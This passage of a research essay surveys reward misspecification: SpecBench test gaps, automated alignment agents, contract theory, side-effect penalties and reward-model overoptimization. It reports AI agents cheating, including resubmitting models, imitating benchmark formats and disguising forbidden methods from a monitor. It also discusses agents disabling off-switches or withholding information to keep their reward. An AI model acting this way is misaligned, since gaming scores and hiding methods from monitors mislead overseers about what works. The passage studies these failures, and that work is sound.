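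An earlier experiment by the same group, reprinted with the benchmark, suggests the same thing. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The gap between their success rates on the visible measure and the real one grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The researchers counted a run as hacking if the small program ran faster on its own but did not speed up the training of a complete model. That could also happen without any hacking, for instance if the small program accounted for very little of the training time.

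### What the gap measures

Similar doubts apply to SpecBench, where a program can fail a held-out test because the agent gamed the visible tests or because it wrote poor code. When Zhao and colleagues inspected a sample of programs, they found deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Far more often, the agent had written a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't pass information to one another. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The researchers say this was not deliberate reward hacking.

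An agent can take a shortcut without intending to, as the robot arm that flipped its brick did, but an honest attempt that falls short is not a shortcut. Such attempts would still produce a gap between visible and held-out test scores. Suppose each feature of a program works 95% of the time, independently of the others. Each visible test needs one feature, and each held-out test needs five at once. The program will pass 95% of the visible tests and about 77% of the held-out ones, a gap of 18 points. If a more skilled agent writes features that work 99% of the time, its program will pass 99% of the visible tests and about 95% of the held-out ones, a gap of 4 points. In this example the gap shrinks as capability rises, though neither agent has gamed the tests.

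Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler developed without their visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, and its developers checked it against an established suite of more than 900 programs. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the established suite does not test for. Zhao and colleagues regard this as reward hacking that results from the structure of a test suite, but it could equally be called a missing feature that nobody had tested for. About half of the held-out tests came from the same established suite, so the comparison favors the compiler.

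A small gap can also be misleading. On the compiler task, some agents had a gap of zero because their programs didn't work and failed both sets of tests. The gap is therefore informative only when the visible scores are high, which they usually were.

Adding tests that combine features to the visible set cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on one database task, which suggests that the agent could do the work but had lacked a reason to. On the compiler task the gap rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that some combinations are hard to implement.

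MMLU is also a coarse measure of capability here, since answering exam questions is not much like building an operating system. The models ran in different harnesses too, so differences between them may partly reflect the software around them. The trend has some independent support, because when the researchers divided the models by their scores on a programming benchmark instead, the stronger group produced more genuine solutions and fewer programs with isolated features. I think SpecBench is fairly good evidence that stronger models more often build what the specification requires. It is weaker evidence on whether they take fewer shortcuts, because it found so few clear ones to compare.

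### Training the habit away

A model that can find shortcuts but rarely takes them does little harm. Developers can work on reducing this tendency directly, without having to fix every flawed objective, and some recent models rarely cheat in published tests.

Part of this work can be automated. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that retrains other models to remove safety failures with little human help. The agent reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias, and compliance with some kinds of jailbreak (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a similar attempt on ten failures, including reward hacking.

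The automated researchers are agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Four other agents first survey the literature on a failure, and five researchers then work on it in parallel. Each proposes a training method and describes it in writing before seeing any results. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy answers from a stronger model. The researcher then trains a small target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scores it. The five researchers share their code and results, and continue until they stop improving, for up to 48 hours.

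For each failure the agents try to improve three to five benchmarks. The score on each is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training has covered:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

Going from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap. The scoring program combines the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them fails to improve. An agent that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 60% with an ordinary average, but it scores zero here. The agents therefore can't do well by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

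On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in nearly all comparisons under Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

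For reward hacking, the agents worked on a model with about two billion parameters, tiny by current standards. They tried to improve its results on tests of whether it would exploit or tamper with a scoring rule, without using the tests as training data. The improvement carried over to an unseen benchmark, a set of text adventures in which the model had to choose between reward and ethical behaviour, but the model's score on school mathematics problems fell by 10 points.

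Scores for following instructions also fell on all ten failures, and on five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers' rule against methods that damaged general ability caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points at these sample sizes. Any one of these drops could be noise, but drops in all ten cases suggest a real loss.

The evidence that training can remove the habit is limited in two other ways. When the agents improved the score on only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise, so success depends on having several different measures of the same failure. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters for shortcuts because later training on tasks with flawed rewards could teach the model the same habit again.

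### Using capable models for the repair

The same experiment is the best evidence so far that capable models can take over some of the work of correcting other models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) had already examined in April whether language models could help align themselves. Chen and colleagues then compared their agents with 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method scored higher on all seven. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a human researcher $150.

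The comparison favoured the agents. The people submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it performed, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates the result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and present the outcome as a case for a division of labour in which humans choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and humans refine what the agents find.

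In another test, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In around 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on Petri's tests for the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This does not show that 2,400 examples could replace Anthropic's training, because the agent was trying to raise this specific score, while Anthropic's training has to cover much more than ten failures.

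Some of the automated researchers took shortcuts themselves. A second monitor, which read the agents' records after each run, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Chen and colleagues counted an agent as cheating when it resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, imitated a benchmark's format in the training data, or disguised a forbidden method from the reviewer. Resubmission accounted for 26 of the 39 cases, and some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a method that the study reports. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more reward-seeking agent might tamper with the scoring.

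The study first appeared on Anthropic's research blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the result better because people had already named each failure, selected benchmarks for it, and checked samples of the questions and answers by hand. The agents did not discover what was wrong with an objective. Somebody had to notice that a brick could be upside down before the Lego reward could be repaired. Chen and colleagues recognise that their agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

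Better agents would not necessarily solve this. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that, apart from the risks that an automated researcher sabotages the work or fails to find a solution, its results could look convincing but contain serious errors, because much alignment research involves vaguely defined tasks that are hard to check. People would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next model. Chen and colleagues agree that such tasks are more dangerous to automate, and chose theirs partly because benchmarks could show whether a fix worked.

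Their agents could also try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train. Some failures may show up only when an agent works for days, and then each fix would be slow and expensive to test. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then still improve, but more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

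## The case that no stated objective can be complete

The automated researchers could repair only failures that somebody had already named and built a benchmark for. The third view is that no objective can be complete. If so, there will always be other failures, and better wording alone can't prevent them all. The fullest statement of this view draws on economics and law, where scholars have studied a similar problem for decades.

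Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward that a designer gives an AI agent with the contract that an employer gives a worker. Ideally, the contract would be complete, meaning that it enforceably specifies what the worker receives for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts leave out much of this. Even with a contract that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, the parties probably don't intend to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

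### Why contracts and rewards leave gaps

Some gaps in a contract exist because the people drafting it can't foresee every circumstance, or because working out the right term for an unlikely one may cost more than the term is worth. Others exist because a court can't enforce a term that depends on something nobody can observe or prove.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that these reasons carry over to rewards fairly directly. Designers also overlook things and stop refining a reward when further work no longer seems worthwhile. The counterpart of an unenforceable term is a reward that no known method can train an agent to follow. For example, designers can reward a self-driving car reasonably easily for arriving fast without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for making room for other drivers is much harder.

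People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose. They may expect to renegotiate once they know more, or prefer to leave a question to a judge who will have better information. Similarly, a designer can release a system now and adjust its reward later, or wait until the reward is better. Releasing it early exposes people to whatever the system does before the adjustment.

The reasons that involve bargaining carry over least well. A party to a contract may keep quiet about a likely problem because raising it would give away valuable information. Machines don't bargain with their designers over rewards, so this has no obvious equivalent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention two partial equivalents. Designers sometimes hide information from a learning algorithm because it then generalises better, and an advanced system that expected people to rewrite its reward might withhold information to keep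 its current one.

They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The word "largely" matters because some objectives are complete for practical purposes. AlphaGo's objective of winning was one, since the rules of Go determine in advance what can happen on the board. The argument is strongest for tasks in the open world, where nobody can list everything that might happen.

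Contract theory also gives a reason not to reward everything that is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Holmström and Milgrom (1991), who considered paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers would then spend more time on test preparation and less on skills such as creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, if the only available reward for considerate driving is unreliable, it may be better for the designer of a self-driving car to weaken the reward for speed.

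### How people fill the gaps

Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. The room was clear during training, but now there is a vase in the way. The robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker paid by the box will walk around the vase even if the contract doesn't mention it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to the unstated terms of a human contract. A worker who breaks the vase may lose her job, find it harder to get another or have to pay for the vase, and she may well feel ashamed. Because both sides know this when they make the agreement, the employer can leave vases out of the contract, and the worker can trust that nobody will expect her to finish the job if the employer locks her out. If they disagree about what the contract implies, a court can decide.

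Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need to draw on outside norms in a similar way. They propose that developers build systems that predict which actions a community would judge wrong and treat a predicted judgment of wrongdoing as a penalty. They think writing the community's norms into the machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. Whether it is acceptable to break the vase, for example, depends on the circumstances. The boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, or those patients might regard the vase as sacred.

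Language models have since become much better at predicting what people would disapprove of. Barnett's observation that GPT-4 generally did what he meant implies that it could supply unstated terms. Yudkowsky's reply to him implies that a model could predict disapproval without weighing that disapproval when it decides what to do. A worker who doesn't care about breaking the vase still has to reckon with her employer and the courts, whereas a model's restraint depends mostly on what its training has instilled. Predicted disapproval is also another proxy, since people can disapprove only of what they notice.

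### What an omission can cost

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls this work "mostly a conceptual framework", and the analogy with contracts doesn't show how much harm an omission does. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this harm mathematically. In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the stated objective includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so at some point increasing one means reducing another. A robot given the stated objective keeps changing the world until that objective is as high as it can go.

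If the robot settles in some final state, every attribute that its objective omits will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the objective includes, and get a higher score.

This need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible value may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that endless optimisation pushes the person's utility below any level one cares to name if two conditions hold:

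- For every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. How low depends on the level of utility in question.

The first condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If it fails, a robot could pursue some incomplete objective forever while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

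When the first condition holds, the reason is usually diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources this uses. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. This assumes that utility and resource use are both simple sums over the attributes, and that more of an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

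For example, suppose the person's utility is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the budget is x + y = 10. The stated objective is x alone.

| x (in the objective) | y (omitted) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

A weak optimiser does little harm here and may do some good. If the world starts at (2, 8), an agent that can only raise x to 5 brings the person to the best possible outcome. An agent that reaches 8 leaves the person exactly as well off as at the start. At 9, utility is only about 1 below its peak. But going from 9.9 to 9.99, which improves the objective by less than 1%, lowers utility by 2.29, because the person has so little y left that each further loss matters a great deal.

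Changing either condition removes the disaster. If utility were x + y, every division of the budget would give a utility of 10, so leaving y out of the objective would do no harm. If y could not fall below 1, the lowest utility an agent could reach by maximising x would be 2.20.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents people's limited attention. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the objective, because the other two are harder to measure. As the system optimizes this objective, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens for every other pair of attributes the designer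 could have chosen.

The loss in this illustration is limited, though. If the objective is the sum of revenue and engagement, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total utility of 14.1 out of a possible 20. It gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero, because the constraint counts squares, so negative values also use up attention. The theorem's more dramatic conclusion depends on omitted attributes that can keep getting worse.

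### Updating the objective

One remedy is to keep changing the objective. In an extension of the model, the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new objective or switches it off. Starting from (2, 8) in the small example, the person would ask for x, see it pass 5, and then ask for y.

This doesn't work against an arbitrary robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in the worst case, the person can do no better than switch it off immediately, because the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its objective. They therefore assume the robot is efficient, meaning it reduces omitted attributes only where this frees resources for the ones in its objective.

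With an efficient robot, the person should choose the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, which are roughly the ones that matter most at the moment. Small improvements in the objective are then guaranteed to be real improvements. The person must also know these sensitivities, and the robot must change the world only slightly between checks and not interfere with the person's ability to change its objective.

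A more capable agent is most likely to break the speed requirement. If an agent can take x from 2 to 9.99 between two checks, the person learns of the problem after the damage is done. Checking more often would help, but people can check only so often and need time to understand what they see.

### Treating the objective as evidence

Another remedy is to have the agent treat its stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose in *Inverse Reward Design*. The agent infers which true rewards would have led a sensible designer to write the stated one, given the environment the designer had in mind.

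Suppose a designer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, without considering that it might meet lava. A robot that meets lava and takes her reward literally may drive straight through it. But on her test maps, a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one she wrote. Her choice of reward is therefore no evidence of how she values lava, and a robot that knows this can be careful.

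The paper expresses this with a formula for how likely a designer is to write a given reward:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the expected true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Using Bayes' rule, the agent turns this into a probability for each possible true reward. It then samples several of them and plans for the worst case. If the sampled values for lava are −10, 0 and 10, it acts as though lava were worth −10 and goes around.

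Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps. In the harder version, each type of terrain produced 50 noisy numbers, none of which identified lava by itself. Lava covered 5% of the test maps but none of the training map. The agent still avoided the lava better than one that took the reward literally. Both did worse when the reward depended on the output of a classifier that sorted terrain into dirt, grass and target. The literal agent did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake some of the lava for the target. The other agent did worse because the classifier's output was not a simple weighted sum of the raw inputs, which made it harder to infer what the true reward might be.

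The method also handled a simple kind of reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about every square during training, but on the test maps one sensor identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. The agent could not tell which sensor Alice had meant to rely on, so it went to a square that both identified as the target.

These results depend on several assumptions. The true reward had to be a weighted sum of the agent's inputs, and the agent had to consider something close to it possible from the start. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the first assumption, but still needs a prior over possible rewards that the agent can update. The original model of designers' errors is simple and doesn't allow for systematic bias. Planning for the worst case also makes the agent avoid unfamiliar things even when they are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the agent will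 need to ask the designer about such cases.

A more basic limitation is that the method assumes the stated reward worked well in training. That fits Alice's oversight, but not the boat in CoastRunners, which learned to circle the lagoon during training. An agent that applied the formula there would treat the circling as evidence that the designers wanted the boat to circle. Inverse reward design is better suited to objectives that fail in new situations than to those with a loophole from the start.

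### Limiting side effects

An agent could also leave alone whatever its objective doesn't mention. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, if the omitted attributes stay fixed and the objective values the others correctly, every improvement in the objective is a real improvement. In the small example, x = 3 and y = 3 leave four units of the budget unused, so a robot that holds y fixed can raise x to 7 and utility from 2.20 to 3.04. At (5, 5), the budget is fully used and the robot can't raise x. The robot also has to protect many attributes that nobody has listed for it.

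Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, offers a way to do without the list. Designers usually correct a reward after seeing what goes wrong, so an agent should above all avoid mistakes that make the correction useless. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place wastes some time, but if it smashes expensive equipment, correcting its reward won't repair the equipment. Broken equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

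Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, subtracts a penalty from the reward:

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / scale.

R(s, a) is the stated reward for action a in state s. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking that action, and Qᵢ(s, nothing) is the best it could expect after doing nothing for one step. The scale keeps penalties comparable between situations, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because disabling its own off-switch would make an agent better able to pursue almost any goal.

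The first tests used five small grid puzzles. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, where nobody could get it out. Turner's agent, given randomly generated auxiliary goals and an accurate model of the puzzles, passed all five, while an agent without the penalty passed two. A version of Turner's agent that learned without a model failed the puzzle with an off-switch.

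Turner then tried the method in SafeLife, a much larger game in which an agent earns reward for building or removing patterns of cells and can damage other patterns along the way. A single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration, was enough to reduce side effects. On one task, the agent caused 39% as many side effects as a standard agent and earned 111% as much reward. On another, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. When λ was too high, the agent stopped moving.

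*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), which first presented the method, concludes that "misspecification may be inevitable, but it need not be disastrous". Turner repeats the sentence in the thesis but doesn't mean it as reassurance about advanced AI. Turner thinks that unless the field changes course, there is about a 70% chance that unaligned AI will wipe out humanity within fifty years.

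Setting λ is part of the difficulty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts it while the agent operates, and extends the method from auxiliary goals to arbitrary scoring functions. This gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. A low rate is useful when each failure is small, but offers less protection when a single failure can't be undone.

A limit on side effects doesn't close loopholes either. The "compiler" that looked up stored answers barely changed the agent's ability to do other things, so a penalty on side effects would hardly have discouraged that shortcut. And sometimes a large side effect is the right choice, as when the vase stands between a patient and urgently needed equipment.

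### If optimisation has limits

One objection to the theorem is that no real agent optimises without end, because developers stop training, tasks finish, and budgets run out. In the small example, an agent that stops at 8 or 9 does no serious harm. Marklund and colleagues, who also argue that a fixed objective can lead to catastrophe, acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically correct the objective.

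The assumption that everything competes for the same resources is also doubtful in many cases. A programmer who asks only for faster code may get simpler code as well, because removing unnecessary steps achieves both. If the omitted good improves along with the stated one, or is independent of it, leaving it out may do no harm. Competition is most plausible when everything draws on one limited resource, such as a user's attention or an agent's computing time.

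These objections count against the claim that incomplete objectives lead to unlimited harm, but they don't show that objectives can be complete. A smaller loss remains even when optimisation is limited, which Wang and Huang derive from their model of a grader that checks only some qualities of an agent's work. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among all the qualities, and its choices depend partly on the grader's score and partly on what the person wants. The share that depends on the score is λ (unrelated to Turner's λ), and if it is above zero, the agent does worse than it could have with the same effort.

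Suppose two qualities matter equally, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The grader checks only one of them and gives it its true weight. With 10 units of effort, the ideal division is 5 and 5, for a total value of 4.47. If λ is 0.5, the agent divides its effort 8 to 2 and the total falls to 4.24, a loss of 5%. The loss is 23% when λ is 0.9, and it reaches its maximum of 29% when the agent optimizes only the score.

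So the loss from an omission depends heavily on how far the agent is working for the score. An agent with λ at zero would divide its effort correctly even under an incomplete objective, much as a conscientious worker walks around the vase. In this example, doubling the agent's effort raises the total value by 41% at any given λ but doesn't change the percentage lost to the omission.

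## What happens when capability rises and the objective stays fixed

The agent in Wang and Huang's model only works harder. It never discovers new ways to score, and such discoveries matter most to the argument that capability adds shortcuts. Researchers can look for them by training agents of different capability on the same flawed objective and measuring how well each achieves the intended goal.

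### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) were the first to systematically study how agents behave as their capability rises and the objective stays fixed. They define an agent's optimisation power as the range of policies it can effectively search, which is close to its reachable set. In each of four simulated environments, they trained agents on a proxy reward, then scored them on a true reward written to represent the intended goal.

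In the traffic environment, the agent drives a few of the cars, and a program drives the many others in a human-like way. In a simulated COVID epidemic based on data from Austin, Texas, an agent tightens or loosens social distancing rules. Other agents fly a plane in the Atari game Riverraid or dose insulin every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

The nine proxies have three kinds of flaw. Some include the right considerations but weight them wrongly, some use the wrong considerations, and one measures too small an area.

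| Environment | Proxy | Flaw | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Considerations | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Area | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Penalises health costs too little | Weights | No |
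| COVID | Ignores political cost | Considerations | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting instead of points | Considerations | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Considerations | Yes, without a sudden shift |

The main test varied the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. True reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it dropped sharply at a particular size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

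One such switch occurred in a task where cars join a highway from a ramp. The intended goal was short commutes without much acceleration, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the car they controlled, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all ten travel at 50 miles per hour, the average speed is 50. If it stays on the ramp and the other nine travel at 60, the average is 54, even though the waiting car never completes its commute.

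Tests on smaller agents would have given little warning of this. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of their three detectors scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

### The cases without a fall

True reward did not fall in the other four cases. In Riverraid, the true reward was the game's score, which normally comes from destroying enemies, but one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better and survived much longer. Because the plane also earned points for each checkpoint it passed, better flying increased both rewards. Some agents found a shortcut, a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level while the game continued.

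Two of the five falls depend on a debatable choice of true reward. The larger insulin networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a fall because they assume the patient wants the cheapest treatment. At their prices of $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, the safer treatment costs more if it uses over about 4,200 extra units per visit prevented. Many patients would still prefer it. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions sooner, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They count this as a fall because the public might resist strict rules before there are signs of infection.

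Pan and colleagues also raised capability in three other ways, each in a single environment. In Riverraid, more training first raised and then lowered the true reward, even though the same proxy had done no harm as networks grew. The count of five might therefore have been different if they had varied training time in every environment. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More accurate information about infections had a similar but smaller effect. A proxy doesn't distinguish between policies that score equally well on it, so an agent may move to one with a lower true reward even when its proxy reward doesn't rise.

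### How a good proxy turns bad

These proxies were not obviously bad measures. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each policy and found it was usually positive. It fell over training but often remained high. Among the environments they tested, only the version of the highway merge that rewarded average speed had a negative correlation.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains geometrically how optimizing a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. Suppose an agent produces amounts x and y of two goods, the true reward is x + 2y, and the proxy is 2x + y. Training starts from zero and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, adding two units of x for each unit of y, so both rewards rise. If the agent can produce only three units in total, it reaches this limit at x = 2 and y = 1, where the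 proxy is 5 and the true reward is 4. It can then raise the proxy only by replacing y with x. At x = 3 and y = 0, the proxy is 6 but the true reward has fallen to 3.

If the limit had been two units of each good, the agent would have stopped adding x at the same point but gone on adding y until it had two of each, and both rewards would have been 6. So the same proxy can be harmful or harmless depending on what the agent can do. The more an agent optimises, the more likely it is to reach a limit where the two rewards diverge, but this need not happen.

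### Pushing a learned reward too far

Most language models have been trained against a reward model, which is itself a neural network. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far this optimization can go before it does harm.

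Human comparisons are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 pairs of answers ranked by the larger model, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

They tried two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. For both methods, the amount of optimisation is d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the distribution of answers has shifted from the original model's. The average gold score, starting from zero, closely followed these formulas:

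best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

Here a describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and b describes how strongly errors in the proxy reduce it later. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.1 for best-of-n sampling. The gold score is 0.9 at d = 1 and peaks at 2.5 at d = 5. By d = 10 it has fallen back to its starting value of zero, while the proxy score keeps rising.

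The values of a and b are not comparable between the two formulas. If a = 1 and b = 0.5 for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero at 7.4. In best-of-n sampling, d grows very slowly with the number of answers. Choosing from 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4, and choosing from 60,000 gives about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula based on results up to 1,000 answers, then successfully tested it up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

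Gao and colleagues think the fall in the gold score comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. The reward model may, for example, keep rewarding length long after longer answers have stopped being better. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed with equal variance, half of each gain in the proxy would on average be a gain in the gold score, and the gold score would never fall.

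Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimisation. In the best-of-n example, halving b to 0.05 would move the peak to d = 10 and double its height to 5. This supports the view that better models shrink the problem, provided the grader improves too. The pattern is less reliable across models from different developers. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one that only looked good or otherwise exploited the scoring. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

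More comparisons also help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their mathematical model limits the improvement to roughly

√(2 × min(K, log(pM))),

in units of the spread of the gold scores. K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Improvement therefore stops when either the optimisation or the information runs out. To make use of one more unit of K, developers would need about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

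The best gold scores in Aouad and colleagues' experiment grew roughly in line with √(log M). On that curve, 500 times as much data would raise the best score by only 40%. The evidence for this exact curve is weaker, since plain log M fits almost as well. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training the language model by reinforcement learning.

Changing the objective during training should help as well. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, reinforcement learning to d = 7.4 gains nothing. If developers covered the same distance in four equal stages and trained a fresh reward model before each, the formula would give a gold score of about 5.1. Gao and colleagues note that this assumes a and b stay the same across stages, which can't hold for arbitrarily many stages.

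### Larger models under the same grader

Gao and colleagues optimised language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. Both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers had thought the larger model might exploit the reward model sooner. It started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. These results complicate the claim that more capable models find more shortcuts, though the comparison covers only two sizes.

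Larger models have since given a similar result. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical questions. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a list of criteria and was often too generous. Among the criteria it had newly credited since the last check, they measured the proportion that three stronger models all rejected. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this proportion rose from 39% to 65% during training. For models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, it also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

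Replacing the grader made a much bigger difference. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the proportion stayed between 15% and 21%. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained against the weak grader lost a quarter of its improvement between steps 200 and 450, while the model trained against the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

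In another experiment, larger models took the shortcut less often. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. Their crudest reward depended only on the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing. A much larger model judged whether each response was reward hacking.

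| Parameters | Responses judged as reward hacking |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% |

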